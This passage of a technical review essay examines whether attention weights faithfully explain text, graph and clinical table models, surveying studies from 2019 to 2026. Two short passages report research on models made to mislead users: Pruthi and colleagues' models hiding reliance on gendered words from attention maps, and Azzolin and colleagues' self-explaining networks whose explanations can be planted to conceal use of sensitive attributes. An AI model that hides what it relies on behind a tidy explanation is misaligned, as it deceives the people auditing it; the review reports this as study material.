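The results depended strongly on the encoder. Recurrent models often kept their decision until most of the weights were removed. Models whose encoder mixed each word with only two neighbours on each side changed their decision much sooner, and those with no mixing changed sooner still. Without mixing, ranking weights by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better, although ranking by the product of the two often required removing fewer weights than either. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator.

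### The reply to the argument from alternative weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but rejected their argument from alternative weights. They objected mainly that the component that computes the weights is trained together with the model's other layers, and replacing the weights afterwards breaks that link. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any single model would produce all of them.

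The search was also easy. Suppose three words have contents of 2, 0.5 and −1. Weights of 20, 60 and 20 percent give an output of 0.5, and so do weights of 50, 0 and 50 percent, although the middle word gets most of the attention in the first case and none in the second. A review with 179 words has 179 weights, which only have to sum to 1 and reproduce one number. Many sets of weights can usually do this, so finding one reveals little about the model.

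Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. This is reasonable if an explanation only has to be a sufficient account, as when either of two symptoms would justify a diagnosis. It is less convincing if the explanation has to identify what the model relied on. They accept that Jain and Wallace's demand for a unique explanation makes sense for this stricter purpose.

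They proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the model with equal weights on all words, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." On two news tasks, equal weights lowered F1, a score that combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct, by less than 0.01. Jain and Wallace's results on those tasks were therefore poor evidence against attention as explanation. On the hospital notes, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, so attention helped there.

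They also trained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights already differed widely between runs, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for these patients were less remarkable than they seemed. However, an explanation that depends on the starting point is unlikely to reassure a doctor.

### Training a model to disagree

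To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models, which they call adversaries, to imitate the original predictions with different attention. With $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original, the loss for each text was

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

Here TVD is the difference between the predicted probabilities, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards greater differences in attention. The last column of the table converts the average divergence into the share of attention that would have to move to previously ignored words to produce it.

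| Task | $\lambda$ | F1 of the original | F1 of the adversary | Average change in probability | Attention moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 59% |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 93% |
| Anaemia | 0.0005 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 69% |
| Anaemia | 0.001 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 83% |

Jain and Wallace were therefore largely right that very different attention weights can accompany nearly the same predictions, even when one trained model has to produce those weights for every patient. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should make anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation hesitate. They also show that the original search exaggerated the effect, because the alternative weights it found were more extreme than those of any trained adversary with similar predictions.

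Their remaining test gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this model too. These are its F1 scores with different weights:

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
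| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The simpler model performs better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learns itself, so the recurrent model's weights are far from arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter also conclude that adversarial weights are usually poor guides. But the adversary in this test had a $\lambda$ of 0.001, and for diabetes it was much less accurate than the original model. For anaemia, where the adversary lost no accuracy, its weights were as useful as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the high proportion of chronic cases and to the adversary's smaller departure from the original attention. The results for film reviews support their conclusion better, because the weights from an adversary that lost no accuracy scored only 0.700, compared with 0.905 for the original weights.

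Even the results on film reviews don't show that the adversary's weights misrepresent how the adversary makes its predictions. If its encoder moves information from "waste" to the vector at "was", a high weight on "was" is accurate but doesn't help a model given only that word. The test measures whether the weights mark informative words, which depends mainly on the data, so it can't show whether they explain what the model did.

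### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg tried to clarify what the two sides were testing in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They identify three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
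- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

They place Jain and Wallace's search under the assumption about similar inputs, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries mainly under the assumption about two models. A successful adversary shows that attention is unfaithful if identical predictions imply identical reasoning, but not if the two networks compute the same predictions in different ways.

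Deletion tests assume that inputs contribute independently to a prediction, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse. It fits poorly with feature graphs, which are designed to capture interactions. If a severity grade and a mortality-risk grade can replace each other, deleting either one alone may leave the prediction unchanged, even though the model needs at least one of them.

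The essay also objects to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will fail on some inputs, and a researcher who looks for a counterexample will usually find one. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input. The diabetes results show why this is useful. A single yes-or-no answer for the whole model would hide the possibility that attention is a reasonable guide for patients whom the model labels as diabetic and a poor one for the rest.

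They argue that measuring faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model. It should not involve correct labels either, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should reveal the bad reasoning.

If explanations helped doctors make better decisions, that would not prove the explanations were faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the prediction. A hospital might reasonably want such a system, but the highlights would not explain why the model gave its answer.

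### Where the dispute stood by 2024

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the literature that followed and found that the answer depends on the task. They describe experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which altering the weights mattered much more when a model worked with two texts, as in translation, than when it classified one. With only one text, attention acts much like a gate that controls how much of each word gets through. Vashishth and colleagues found that this did not hold for self-attention, where the words of one text attend to each other.

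The review also weakens the one point on which Jain and Wallace and their critics had agreed. Neely and colleagues compared several established explanation methods and found that they agreed only slightly with one another, so a low correlation with these methods is not enough to reject attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this objection. In their recurrent models, gradients and leave-one-out scores generally correlated more strongly with each other than with attention.

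More worryingly, Pruthi and colleagues showed that attention maps can be used to deceive people deliberately. They trained models on gender-biased data and penalised them for putting attention on words such as pronouns. The models still relied on those words, but the words disappeared from the attention maps, so users believed the models were unbiased. Bibal and colleagues conclude that how to evaluate faithfulness is still an open question.

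Lopardo and colleagues argue that neither side had a solid theoretical foundation and that experiments alone had not settled the matter. Besides their formula for gradients, they derived one for LIME, the method that removes words at random. For a long text and a model with one attention head, the LIME score of word $t$ is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,\big(\alpha_t c_t - \alpha_t^{*} c_t^{*}\big),$$

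where the starred terms are the attention and content of the placeholder that replaces the word. Unlike attention alone, the LIME score therefore reflects the word's content.

They conclude that gradients and LIME can give more valuable insights than attention, but warn that approximation errors may build up in networks with more than one layer. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) likewise reports that several studies found that standard attention cannot truly explain decisions.

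### Which arguments apply to feature graphs

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the early studies mainly tested encoder models that classify text. Feature graphs differ from these models in ways that weaken some of the objections and strengthen others.

In a model with one layer, the objection about mixing applies to node attention but not to edge attention. In the network of Guo and colleagues, each vector that enters the attention layer comes from one type of variable, so edge attention resembles attention in the text models without mixing, where it did best. Node attention comes after message passing and resembles attention on top of a recurrent encoder. The mixing may even be worse, because columns have no order and a fully connected layer lets every variable mix with every other at once. The interaction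 score multiplies the two kinds of attention, so it has the same problem. In a network with several layers, edge attention also has this problem from the second layer on.

The argument from alternative weights applies to node attention for the same arithmetical reason as in text. A graph with 47 nodes has 47 node weights and only two conditions to meet, so there will almost always be very different sets of weights that give the same output. In both cases, the existence of such sets proves little unless someone trains a complete model that produces them.

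Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to altering weights is stronger for edge attention than it was for text. A single GAT head computes all 2,209 edge weights from 94 numbers, one for each node as a source and one for each as a destination. If an experimenter shuffled the weights separately at each node, the ranking of source nodes would differ from one node to another, which static attention rules out. A model's response to the shuffled weights would be difficult to interpret.

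Static attention also affects how far the findings of Vashishth and colleagues apply to GATs. They exempted self-attention from the comparison with gates, and edge attention is a form of self-attention. But because a GAT head's ranking of sources is fixed, it may behave more like a gate on each variable than one would expect of self-attention.

Deleting an input is more complicated in a table than in a text, because a text missing one word is usually still an ordinary text, while a patient always has an age and a blood pressure. "No" is a natural replacement for a yes-or-no diagnosis, but the experimenter has to choose a value for blood pressure. The LIME formula shows why the choice matters. If a patient's blood pressure is already average, replacing it with the average changes nothing, however much attention the variable receives. Lopardo and colleagues found that the formula worked well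 for texts of a few dozen words, and the clinical graphs have about that many variables. However, those graphs also have a second attention step, which the formula does not cover.

Fixed columns also allow a better baseline than equal weights, because each column has the same meaning for every patient, unlike a word position in a note. Researchers could calculate each variable's average attention, fix the weights at those values for everyone, and retrain the model. If it predicted just as well, the differences in attention that make each patient's graph look personal would be unnecessary for the task, though the original model might still use them.

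In the one test of equal weights on bedside measurements, Wang and colleagues retrained GARLIC with the same weight on every signal. It became much less accurate, so its attention layer passes Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test. In Guo and colleagues' length-of-stay study, the ordinary deep network matched the graph model without any attention, which suggests that the task does not require attention.

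### Recent tests on hospital records and tables

The most relevant recent evidence supports the product of weight and gradient. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, compared six explanation methods on diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV. They trained three networks, two with attention and one without, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They then removed the inputs each method ranked as important and, separately, those it ranked as unimportant. If a method is faithful, the predicted probability should drop a lot in the first case and only a little in the second.

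The best-performing method, by Chefer and colleagues, weights the attention maps by their gradients. It beat random rankings in all six combinations of task and attention model, integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input) in four, and every other method in at least five. It was about 15 times as fast as integrated gradients. Explaining all 137,778 predictions in the mortality data with SHAP would have taken an estimated 300 hours, or about eight seconds per patient.

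Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is a faithful and efficient tool "when leveraged properly". They did not include unmodified attention weights in the comparison, so the result does not show that the charts of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the clinical graph papers are faithful. It does suggest that researchers could improve those charts by computing the same kind of product, which would not require retraining an existing graph model. The product may still lose the direction of an effect. For example, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a related method that sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying, which hides the inputs that count against a prediction.

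*CVTA* (2026), which introduces a model for irregularly timed measurements, is more favourable and concludes that the model's attention weights are "indeed faithful". Its test follows Serrano and Smith: it sets the three largest or three smallest weights to zero, rescales the others and measures the change in prediction error. But erasing the largest weights changes the mixture most by construction, and Serrano and Smith's models also passed that kind of test. Serrano and Smith found the weaknesses when they compared attention with a gradient ranking.

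Other researchers have tested attention on artificial tables in which they know which columns matter. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) studied TabPFN, a transformer that learns from many artificial tables in advance and can predict on a new one without further training. In the test data, two columns were informative and the rest were random. Attention and SHAP both picked out the informative pair and ranked the same column first.

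*TabPFN-Wide* (2025) derives an importance score from the attention between each column and the outcome, but warns that attention maps can differ substantially between heads and layers. *TabOmics* (2026), a model for tables with very many biological measurements, uses a similar score. It cites the 2019 dispute and checks the score on artificial tables whose informative columns are known. These checks mainly test whether attention describes the data, but they also give indirect evidence about the model, since a model that predicts well must use some informative columns. However, separating two useful columns from pure noise is much easier than deciding which of two overlapping severity grades a model relied on.

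Some designers have responded by replacing the weights with a selection of inputs. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks for Diagnosis Prediction*, call the reliability of attention "arguable" and cite all three 2019 papers. They also complain that a weight on every past diagnosis makes the explanation as long as the record. Their model selects several small groups of diagnoses from a patient's visits and bases its prediction on those groups, which a doctor can edit. However, it selects them after message passing has mixed each diagnosis's vector with those of other diagnoses from the same patient. A diagnosis outside every group can therefore still influence the prediction through the vectors of those inside, as neighbouring words did in the recurrent text models.

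## Testing edge attention by weakening edges

In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the same question as the 2019 text experiments, but in graph attention networks. They weakened edges in trained networks and checked whether attention predicted the effect on the output. Earlier graph papers that used attention as an explanation had usually averaged each edge's weights over the layers. Shin and colleagues thought this averaging made attention look like a worse explanation than it was, and proposed a better way to combine the weights. In a network with one attention layer, their score is the same as the interaction score of Guo and colleagues, so their results are directly relevant to the clinical models.

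### One edge, several routes

The score depends on how information reaches the target, the node whose class the network predicts. In the last layer, the target receives information from its neighbours and itself. In the layer before, each of those nodes receives information from its own neighbours and itself. These steps form a computation tree, with the target at the root and one level for each layer. The same edge can appear in several places in the tree.

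Shin and colleagues give an example from a two-layer GAT with node 27 as the target. The edge from node 40 to node 27 acts twice. In the second layer, it carries information straight to the target with a weight of 0.25. In the first layer, it carries information to node 27 with a weight of 0.9, and node 27 then keeps a quarter of the result through its edge to itself. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the routes gives

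$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475 .$$

Averaging the two layers would give 0.575, because it counts the 0.9 in full even though the next step reduces its effect to a quarter. For distant edges, averaging also includes second-layer weights that have no effect. The edge from node 70 to node 40, for example, can affect node 27 only in the first layer, because there is no third layer to pass on what node 40 receives in the second.

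Write $A^{(l)}$ for the attention matrix of layer $l$, with the shares that node $i$ takes in row $i$. In a network with $L$ layers, the score of the edge from $j$ to $i$ for the target $v$ is

$$\phi^{v}_{ji} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vi}\;\alpha^{(m)}_{ji}.$$

For $m = L$, nothing is left to multiply, so the bracket is 1 if $i$ is the target and 0 otherwise. Shin and colleagues call this score GAtt. U-GAT used a similar product to rank patients, but GAtt ranks edges.

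### Setting a score to zero

To test GAtt, Shin and colleagues picked 100 target nodes in each of seven networks. Four were citation networks, and three consisted of linked web pages from university computer science departments. For each edge in a target's tree, they set the edge's raw score to zero before the softmax and ran the model again.

They set the edge's raw score to zero to avoid two problems. Deleting the edge could produce a graph unlike anything in the training data, so a large change in the output could come from the unusual input. Erasing the edge's weight after the softmax would leave weights that no longer sum to 1, which never happens when the network runs normally.

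However, a raw score of zero does not switch an edge off, because the softmax turns it into $\exp(0) = 1$ and the edge keeps a share of the attention. The size of that share depends on the other scores. Suppose three edges enter a node with scores of 2, 1 and 1, which give shares of 58, 21 and 21 percent. Setting the first score to zero cuts its share to 16 percent. Scores of 0, −1 and −1 give the same initial shares, but setting the first to zero changes nothing. With scores of −1, −2 and −2, the change meant to weaken the first edge raises its share from 58 to 79 percent.

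The test used the same changes for every explanation, so it can still compare them fairly within one network. But the correlations are hard to compare between networks whose raw scores differ in typical size.

### Results for GAT and GATv2

The main measure was the correlation between an edge's score and the fall in the probability of the predicted class. A second measure was an AUROC for how well the score identified the edges whose weakening changed the predicted class. These are the results on Cora, a network of 2,708 papers, for models with two layers and one head:

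| Score | Correlation, GAT | Correlation, GATv2 | AUROC, GAT | AUROC, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Averaged attention | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

For two-layer GATs, GAtt's correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across the seven networks, compared with 0.08 to 0.37 for averaged attention. This is good evidence that how the weights are combined matters, and that someone who tests only the average may wrongly conclude that the weights contain little information.

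For two-layer GATv2 models, GAtt's correlations were only 0.05 to 0.27. Shin and colleagues attribute the gap to GAT's static attention, which they think makes its weights behave more predictably. If so, static attention makes a GAT edge's weight a better guide to the output, even though it also makes the edge poor evidence of a special relation between two variables. The arbitrary meaning of a zero score may also contribute, since GAT and GATv2 need not produce raw scores of similar size.

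They stress the AUROC instead, because it measures whether the prediction changes, and GATv2 does well on it. But some of these figures may depend on very few cases. On Pubmed, another citation network, random scores got an AUROC of 0.13 for the two-layer GATv2, when they should get about 0.5. A gap that large is unlikely unless only a handful of edges changed the prediction, so GAtt's 0.997 on the same data is less impressive than it looks.

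A high correlation can also depend on a few edges with large effects. On Arxiv, the largest citation network, GAtt's ordinary correlation for the two-layer GAT was 0.78, but its rank correlation was only 0.26. GAtt scored the few most important edges highly, but its ranking of the rest was fairly uninformative. That may be enough to show the top ten edges, but not to interpret the order of the others.

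It is also unclear how much of GAtt's success comes from the learned weights. On Cora, adding up an edge's weights wherever it appears in the tree, without multiplying along the routes, gave a correlation of 0.77. Most of the improvement over the average therefore came from counting where and how often each edge appears in the tree. In the example with node 27, the last-layer weights were all roughly 0.25, as they would be if four sources shared attention equally. Computing GAtt with equal shares at every node would have shown how much the learned weights contribute, but the comparison included only averaged and random scores. It also left out gradients, which had often performed better than attention in Serrano and Smith's text experiments.

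### Networks with a known answer

Shin and colleagues also used two artificial datasets with known correct edges. In BA-Shapes, the network classifies nodes by their position in small house-shaped groups attached to a larger graph, and the correct edges are those of the house. In Infection, the network predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected node, and the correct edges form the path between them. The table gives the AUROC for identifying the correct edges in three-layer networks. Saliency, one of the post-hoc methods, uses the gradient of the output.

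| Network and data | GAtt | Averaged attention | Saliency | Best post-hoc method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, BA-Shapes | 0.959 | 0.798 | 0.956 | 0.992 |
| GAT, Infection | 0.998 | 0.879 | 0.824 | 0.947 |
| GATv2, BA-Shapes | 0.962 | 0.788 | 0.963 | 0.992 |
| GATv2, Infection | 0.863 | 0.472 | 0.771 | 0.818 |

GAtt beat all seven post-hoc methods on Infection and came close to the best on BA-Shapes. These results mainly concern the data, because a network might classify a node correctly without using the edges the designers had in mind. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, credit Faber and colleagues with pointing out this mismatch. It matters less for Infection, where a network can hardly compute a node's distance to an infected node unless information travels along the path between them.

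GATv2 classified 99.9 percent of the Infection test nodes correctly, compared with 92.7 percent for GAT, but its attention weights matched the correct paths less well than GAT's did.

### From citations to patients

GAtt also applies to the clinical models if one treats the pooling step as a further layer, in which an artificial summary node takes the share $\beta_i$ from each variable. In the model of Guo and colleagues, the tree then has the summary at the root, 47 variables below it and 47 sources below each of those. An edge from $j$ to $i$ appears once, and only one step follows it, so its score is

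$$\phi_{ji} = \beta_i\,\alpha_{ji}.$$

The experiments give some support to multiplying the two kinds of attention, as the interaction score does, at least for models with GAT layers. They give much less support to the scores that Xu and colleagues took from GATv2.

Shin and colleagues tried a similar extension to whole graphs, using three-layer GATs with a plain sum as the readout. For molecules that may cause mutations, the AUROC for predicting a change of class was 0.87 for GAtt and 0.47 for averaged attention. For telling doctors from nurses in a hospital contact network, the figures were 0.60 and 0.57. The hospital result is weak, so the success on Cora may not carry over to every graph.

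Clinical feature graphs also differ greatly from citation networks. A paper in Cora has about four links, so some edges are closer to the target than others, and GAtt gains a lot from distinguishing them. In a fully connected feature graph with one attention layer, every edge is equally far from the summary. Shin and colleagues note that each edge in a fully connected graph appears once per layer, and that such models need a different analysis. They excluded graph transformers from their study, so it does not cover Graphormer either.

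The average attention share is also much smaller in a feature graph. It is about 2 percent with 47 nodes, compared with about 20 percent in Cora when each node's edge to itself is counted. Weakening a typical edge will therefore change very little, and a test would depend on the few edges with large shares.

The messages in hospital records may also differ from those in citation networks. Papers that cite each other usually belong to the same field, so most messages support the predicted class, and weakening one tends to lower the model's confidence. Attention weights can track these effects even though they have no sign, because most of the effects point the same way. In a hospital record, one variable may raise the predicted risk while another lowers it, and the sign then matters. The web-page networks offer a partial check, because their linked pages usually belong to different classes.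 GAtt's correlations for two-layer GATs were only a little lower on these networks (0.69 to 0.81) than on the citation networks (0.78 to 0.88). This suggests that opposing effects may be a smaller problem than feared, but each web-page network has at most 251 pages, and the models classified little more than half of the test pages correctly.

Averaging the heads could do more harm in a clinical model than it did here. When Shin and colleagues increased the number of heads from one to eight, GAtt's correlation on Pubmed fell from 0.88 to 0.82 with two layers and from 0.85 to 0.60 with three. They found that the heads of a four-head model were almost interchangeable, but the published weights for the 46-year-old man in intensive care suggest that each head concentrated on a different variable. Averaging such heads loses more information.

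A test on images comes closer to the clinical design, because each image has its own small graph. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) treats parts of an image as nodes and uses a GAT to help predict how the picture is composed. Removing the nodes with the most outgoing attention lowered the model's confidence faster than removing nodes at random, and removing those with the least had little effect until few nodes remained. The F1 score was 73.8 percent with only the top three nodes and 36.9 percent with only the bottom three. Outgoing attention therefore separated useful nodes from less useful ones, but the paper compared it only with random and reversed orders, which are easier to beat than gradient-based rankings.

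*Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) removed edges in order of attention from GAT, GATv2 and a graph transformer. On ordinary graphs, attention was a reasonable guide to which edges mattered to the predictions in all three models. It became unreliable after an attacker added misleading nodes, and removing edges sometimes raised accuracy. A faithfulness score from clean data may therefore not hold when the data change.

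### Two ways to remove an edge

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that even removing an edge entirely can mean different things. Deleting the edge makes the softmax redistribute its attention weight among the remaining edges, while setting its message to zero leaves their weights unchanged.

Silencing an edge and deleting it can have opposite effects. For the invented patient with the respiratory diagnosis, silencing the edge from age lowers the log-odds of a long stay by 0.035, while deleting it raises them by 0.14. A researcher could therefore report that age raised or lowered this patient's risk, depending on which method they used.

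If the deleted edge had the share $\alpha_{ri}$, every remaining share grows by the factor $1/(1-\alpha_{ri})$. In a single attention layer, the two interventions therefore leave the node with sums that differ by

$$\frac{\alpha_{ri}}{1-\alpha_{ri}}\sum_{j \neq r}\alpha_{ji} W h_j .$$

For an edge with the average share of 2 percent, the difference is about a fiftieth of what the other edges supply. With a share of 25 percent it is a third of what they supply, and with 90 percent it is nine times what they supply. The choice hardly matters for most edges in a feature graph, except the thick ones that clinicians see, where it matters a great deal.

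Di Mauro and colleagues measured the consequences in trained networks. They ranked edges by integrated gradients, once for each kind of removal. They then removed up to half of the edges, starting at the top of each ranking, and recorded how far the model's output for its predicted class fell. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, the comparison between the two rankings depended on which kind of removal the test used. In nine of those 10, each ranking did better under the kind of removal that had produced it. Only three of the 11 combinations used GATv2, and all three involved molecules. They also checked networks that add up messages without shares, where the two kinds of removal must agree, and found that they did.

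They consider neither kind of removal correct in general, since the right choice depends on the question. Deletion shows what would happen without the connection, while silencing shows what the message contributes when everything else stays in place. Deletion has a natural meaning in a citation network, because a paper could easily have had one fewer citation. But in a fully connected feature graph, every patient has every edge, so a graph with a missing edge does not correspond to any possible patient. Silencing shows more clearly what a message does in the model, but it creates internal states that never arose in training.

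The effects of removing several edges do not add up either. In the same patient, deleting the edges from age and heart rate separately raises the log-odds by 0.14 and 0.30, but deleting both raises them by 1.19, because the respiratory node then has only its own strong message. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for graph networks without attention, whose output is locally linear in the edges only if they have a single graph layer. A test that removes edges one at a time can therefore miss their combined effect.

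A deletion test also needs a sensible baseline. Agarwal and colleagues compared explanation methods for graph networks on nine datasets and found that randomly chosen edges were sometimes at least as faithful as edges chosen by established methods. They measured faithfulness by how closely the model's output on the selected part of the graph matched its output on the whole graph. If a network hardly uses its edges, almost any selection will score well on this measure.

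### Training the attention to be an explanation

GAT learns its attention weights only to improve predictions. In *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, Miao, Liu and Li (2022) tried to make attention informative by training it under a constraint. During training, their method, GSAT, randomly keeps each edge from $u$ to $v$ with its own probability $p_{uv}$ and predicts from the remaining graph.

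A penalty keeps each probability near a default $r$, usually 0.7:

$$p_{uv}\ln\frac{p_{uv}}{r} + (1-p_{uv})\ln\frac{1-p_{uv}}{1-r}.$$

The penalty is zero when an edge is present with probability 0.7, 0.36 when it is always present, and 1.20 when it is always absent. An edge that is missing three times in ten is an unreliable source of information. Raising its probability towards 1 makes it more reliable, but this is worthwhile only if the prediction improves by more than the added penalty. The edges with the highest probabilities form the explanation. The probabilities do not have to sum to 1, so an edge can rank highly without lowering the probabilities of other edges.

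Miao and colleagues tested whether these edges matched known answers. On molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, GSAT found the relevant chemical groups with an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.910 for the best of five other methods. On artificial graphs with house and ring patterns, the figures were 0.987 and 0.925. GSAT did less well on artificial graphs with misleading backgrounds. In the hardest version it scored 0.720, slightly below the best competitor's 0.723, although starting from an already trained network raised its score to 0.836. Without the random switching, GSAT found the right edges much less reliably.

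They also proved that, under certain assumptions, selecting the part of the graph that determines the label best meets GSAT's training objective. One assumption is that the label, apart from random noise, also determines that part of the graph. For a yes-or-no outcome, this allows only one relevant pattern for "yes" and one for "no". Some artificial graphs meet this assumption, but hospital patients don't, because they stay in intensive care for many different reasons.

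Neither the proof nor the scores show whether GSAT's explanations are faithful. Matching a known chemical group suggests that the weights describe the data, but the network may have used the data differently. *i-WiViG* (2025), which introduces a competing method for images, tested faithfulness more directly. It added edges in order of importance, removed them in the same order, and compared the two curves. A larger difference is better. GSAT scored 0.04, 0.0 and −0.1 on three datasets, while the new method scored 0.51, 0.45 and 0.21.

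That result is weaker evidence against GSAT than it seems. GSAT's edge probabilities averaged about 0.5 on all three datasets and hardly varied on one of them, so the ranking of edges there was close to arbitrary. A penalty that outweighed the benefit to prediction would have this effect, because it would hold every edge near its default value. Tuning the penalty for each dataset might have improved the results, but researchers testing a competing method have little incentive to do so. The result still shows that training attention to serve as an explanation doesn't guarantee an informative one.

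Others examined this class of models, known as self-explainable graph networks. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found limitations in both the models and the measures of faithfulness. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, showed that an explanation can score well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another.

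*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) illustrates why. It calls an explanation sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything else changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation does. It combines the two scores into a faithfulness score, which is zero if either of them is zero. Suppose a model predicts a long stay for anyone with a serious infection, and a patient has two. An explanation that includes only one of them is sufficient but not necessary, because the other infection would produce the same prediction, so its faithfulness is zero. A fully faithful explanation would have to include both. A method that looks for the smallest set of edges that determines the prediction will tend to leave one out.

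*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, by Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), reports a more serious failure, in which self-explainable networks can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their predictions. An invented clinical example shows how this might happen. One part of the network reads the whole record and decides that the risk is high. It then selects the edge from marital status to insurance, and for low-risk patients it selects a different edge. The second part has learned that the first edge means "high". The selected edge alone reproduces the prediction, so the explanation passes a test of sufficiency, but it omits the illness that led to the decision. GSAT also computes its edge probabilities after its network has processed the whole graph, so its design does not rule out this failure.

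Azzolin and colleagues report that such explanations can arise naturally, and that someone could plant them to hide a model's use of sensitive attributes. They propose a new measure that identifies these explanations in both cases. Good accuracy and a tidy explanation are therefore not enough to show a hospital how a model makes its predictions, even when its designers built it to explain itself.

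### Tests on clinical graph models

The clinical experiments closest to Shin and colleagues' test each omit part of it. Guo and colleagues did not report how the predictions changed, the GARLIC team trained new models, and Fan and colleagues tested attention only in combination with gradients.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have weakened the edges of a trained clinical feature graph and compared the effects with its attention weights. Nor does any seem to have compared those weights with SHAP values for the same model. Such work may still exist in the medical literature.

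Biomedical researchers usually remove part of the data and retrain the model instead. Sadeghi, Hajati and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable graph-based models on multimodal biomedical data integration*, reviewed 31 studies and found that many assess a type of data this way, by measuring the loss of accuracy. They describe two studies in which Qu and colleagues did this with edges between brain regions, removing one edge at a time from every patient's graph. As with GARLIC, this method cannot show whether the original model used the edge, because the model is retrained.

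Removing a variable from a patient graph can change which patients are linked. Rebuilding the graph mixes the effect of losing the variable with the effect of the new neighbours, while keeping the old graph may connect patients who are no longer similar. Sadeghi and colleagues consider neither comparison fair. Fully connected feature graphs avoid this problem because their edges do not depend on the data.

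The missing test would require no retraining of the length-of-stay model. A researcher could silence each of its 2,209 edges in turn, record the new probability of discharge, and correlate the size of the change with $\alpha_{ji}\beta_i$. Repeating this with deletion would show whether the correlation depends on how the edges are removed. The most useful baseline would be $\beta_i/47$, which keeps the node attention but gives every edge into a node the same share. If this baseline predicted the changes as well as $\alpha_{ji}\beta_i$ did, a clinician would learn nothing more about the model's behaviour from the learned edge weights than from the node attention alone.

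## Do learned graphs recover the real dependencies between variables?

Even if an attention weight tracked a model's predictions perfectly, it might not reflect a real relationship between variables in patients. Readers of a feature graph may still assume that linked variables depend on each other in real life. Nobody can check this on hospital records because their true graph is unknown, so Dubbeldam and colleagues generated artificial tables from graphs they had specified, trained four graph-based table models on them, and compared the learned graphs with the true ones.

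### What counts as a dependency

Researchers do not agree on what an edge in a feature graph means. Li and colleagues describe edges as correlations between variables in their survey of graph networks for tables. Dubbeldam and colleagues use a stricter definition from statistics, leaving out an edge only if two variables are conditionally independent, meaning that neither adds information about the other when all the remaining variables are known.

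They illustrate this with a chain, $x_0 - x_1 - x_2$. In an invented clinical version, $x_0$ is the dose of a drug, $x_1$ is its level in the blood and $x_2$ is the heart rate, and the dose affects the heart rate only through the blood level. If each neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.8, dose and heart rate have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so a graph of correlations would link all three pairs. The blood level alone explains 64 percent of the variation in heart rate. The dose alone explains 41 percent, but adding it to the blood level does not raise the 64 percent. The true graph therefore has no edge between dose and heart rate.

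For normally distributed variables, the missing edges appear as zeros when one inverts the correlation matrix:

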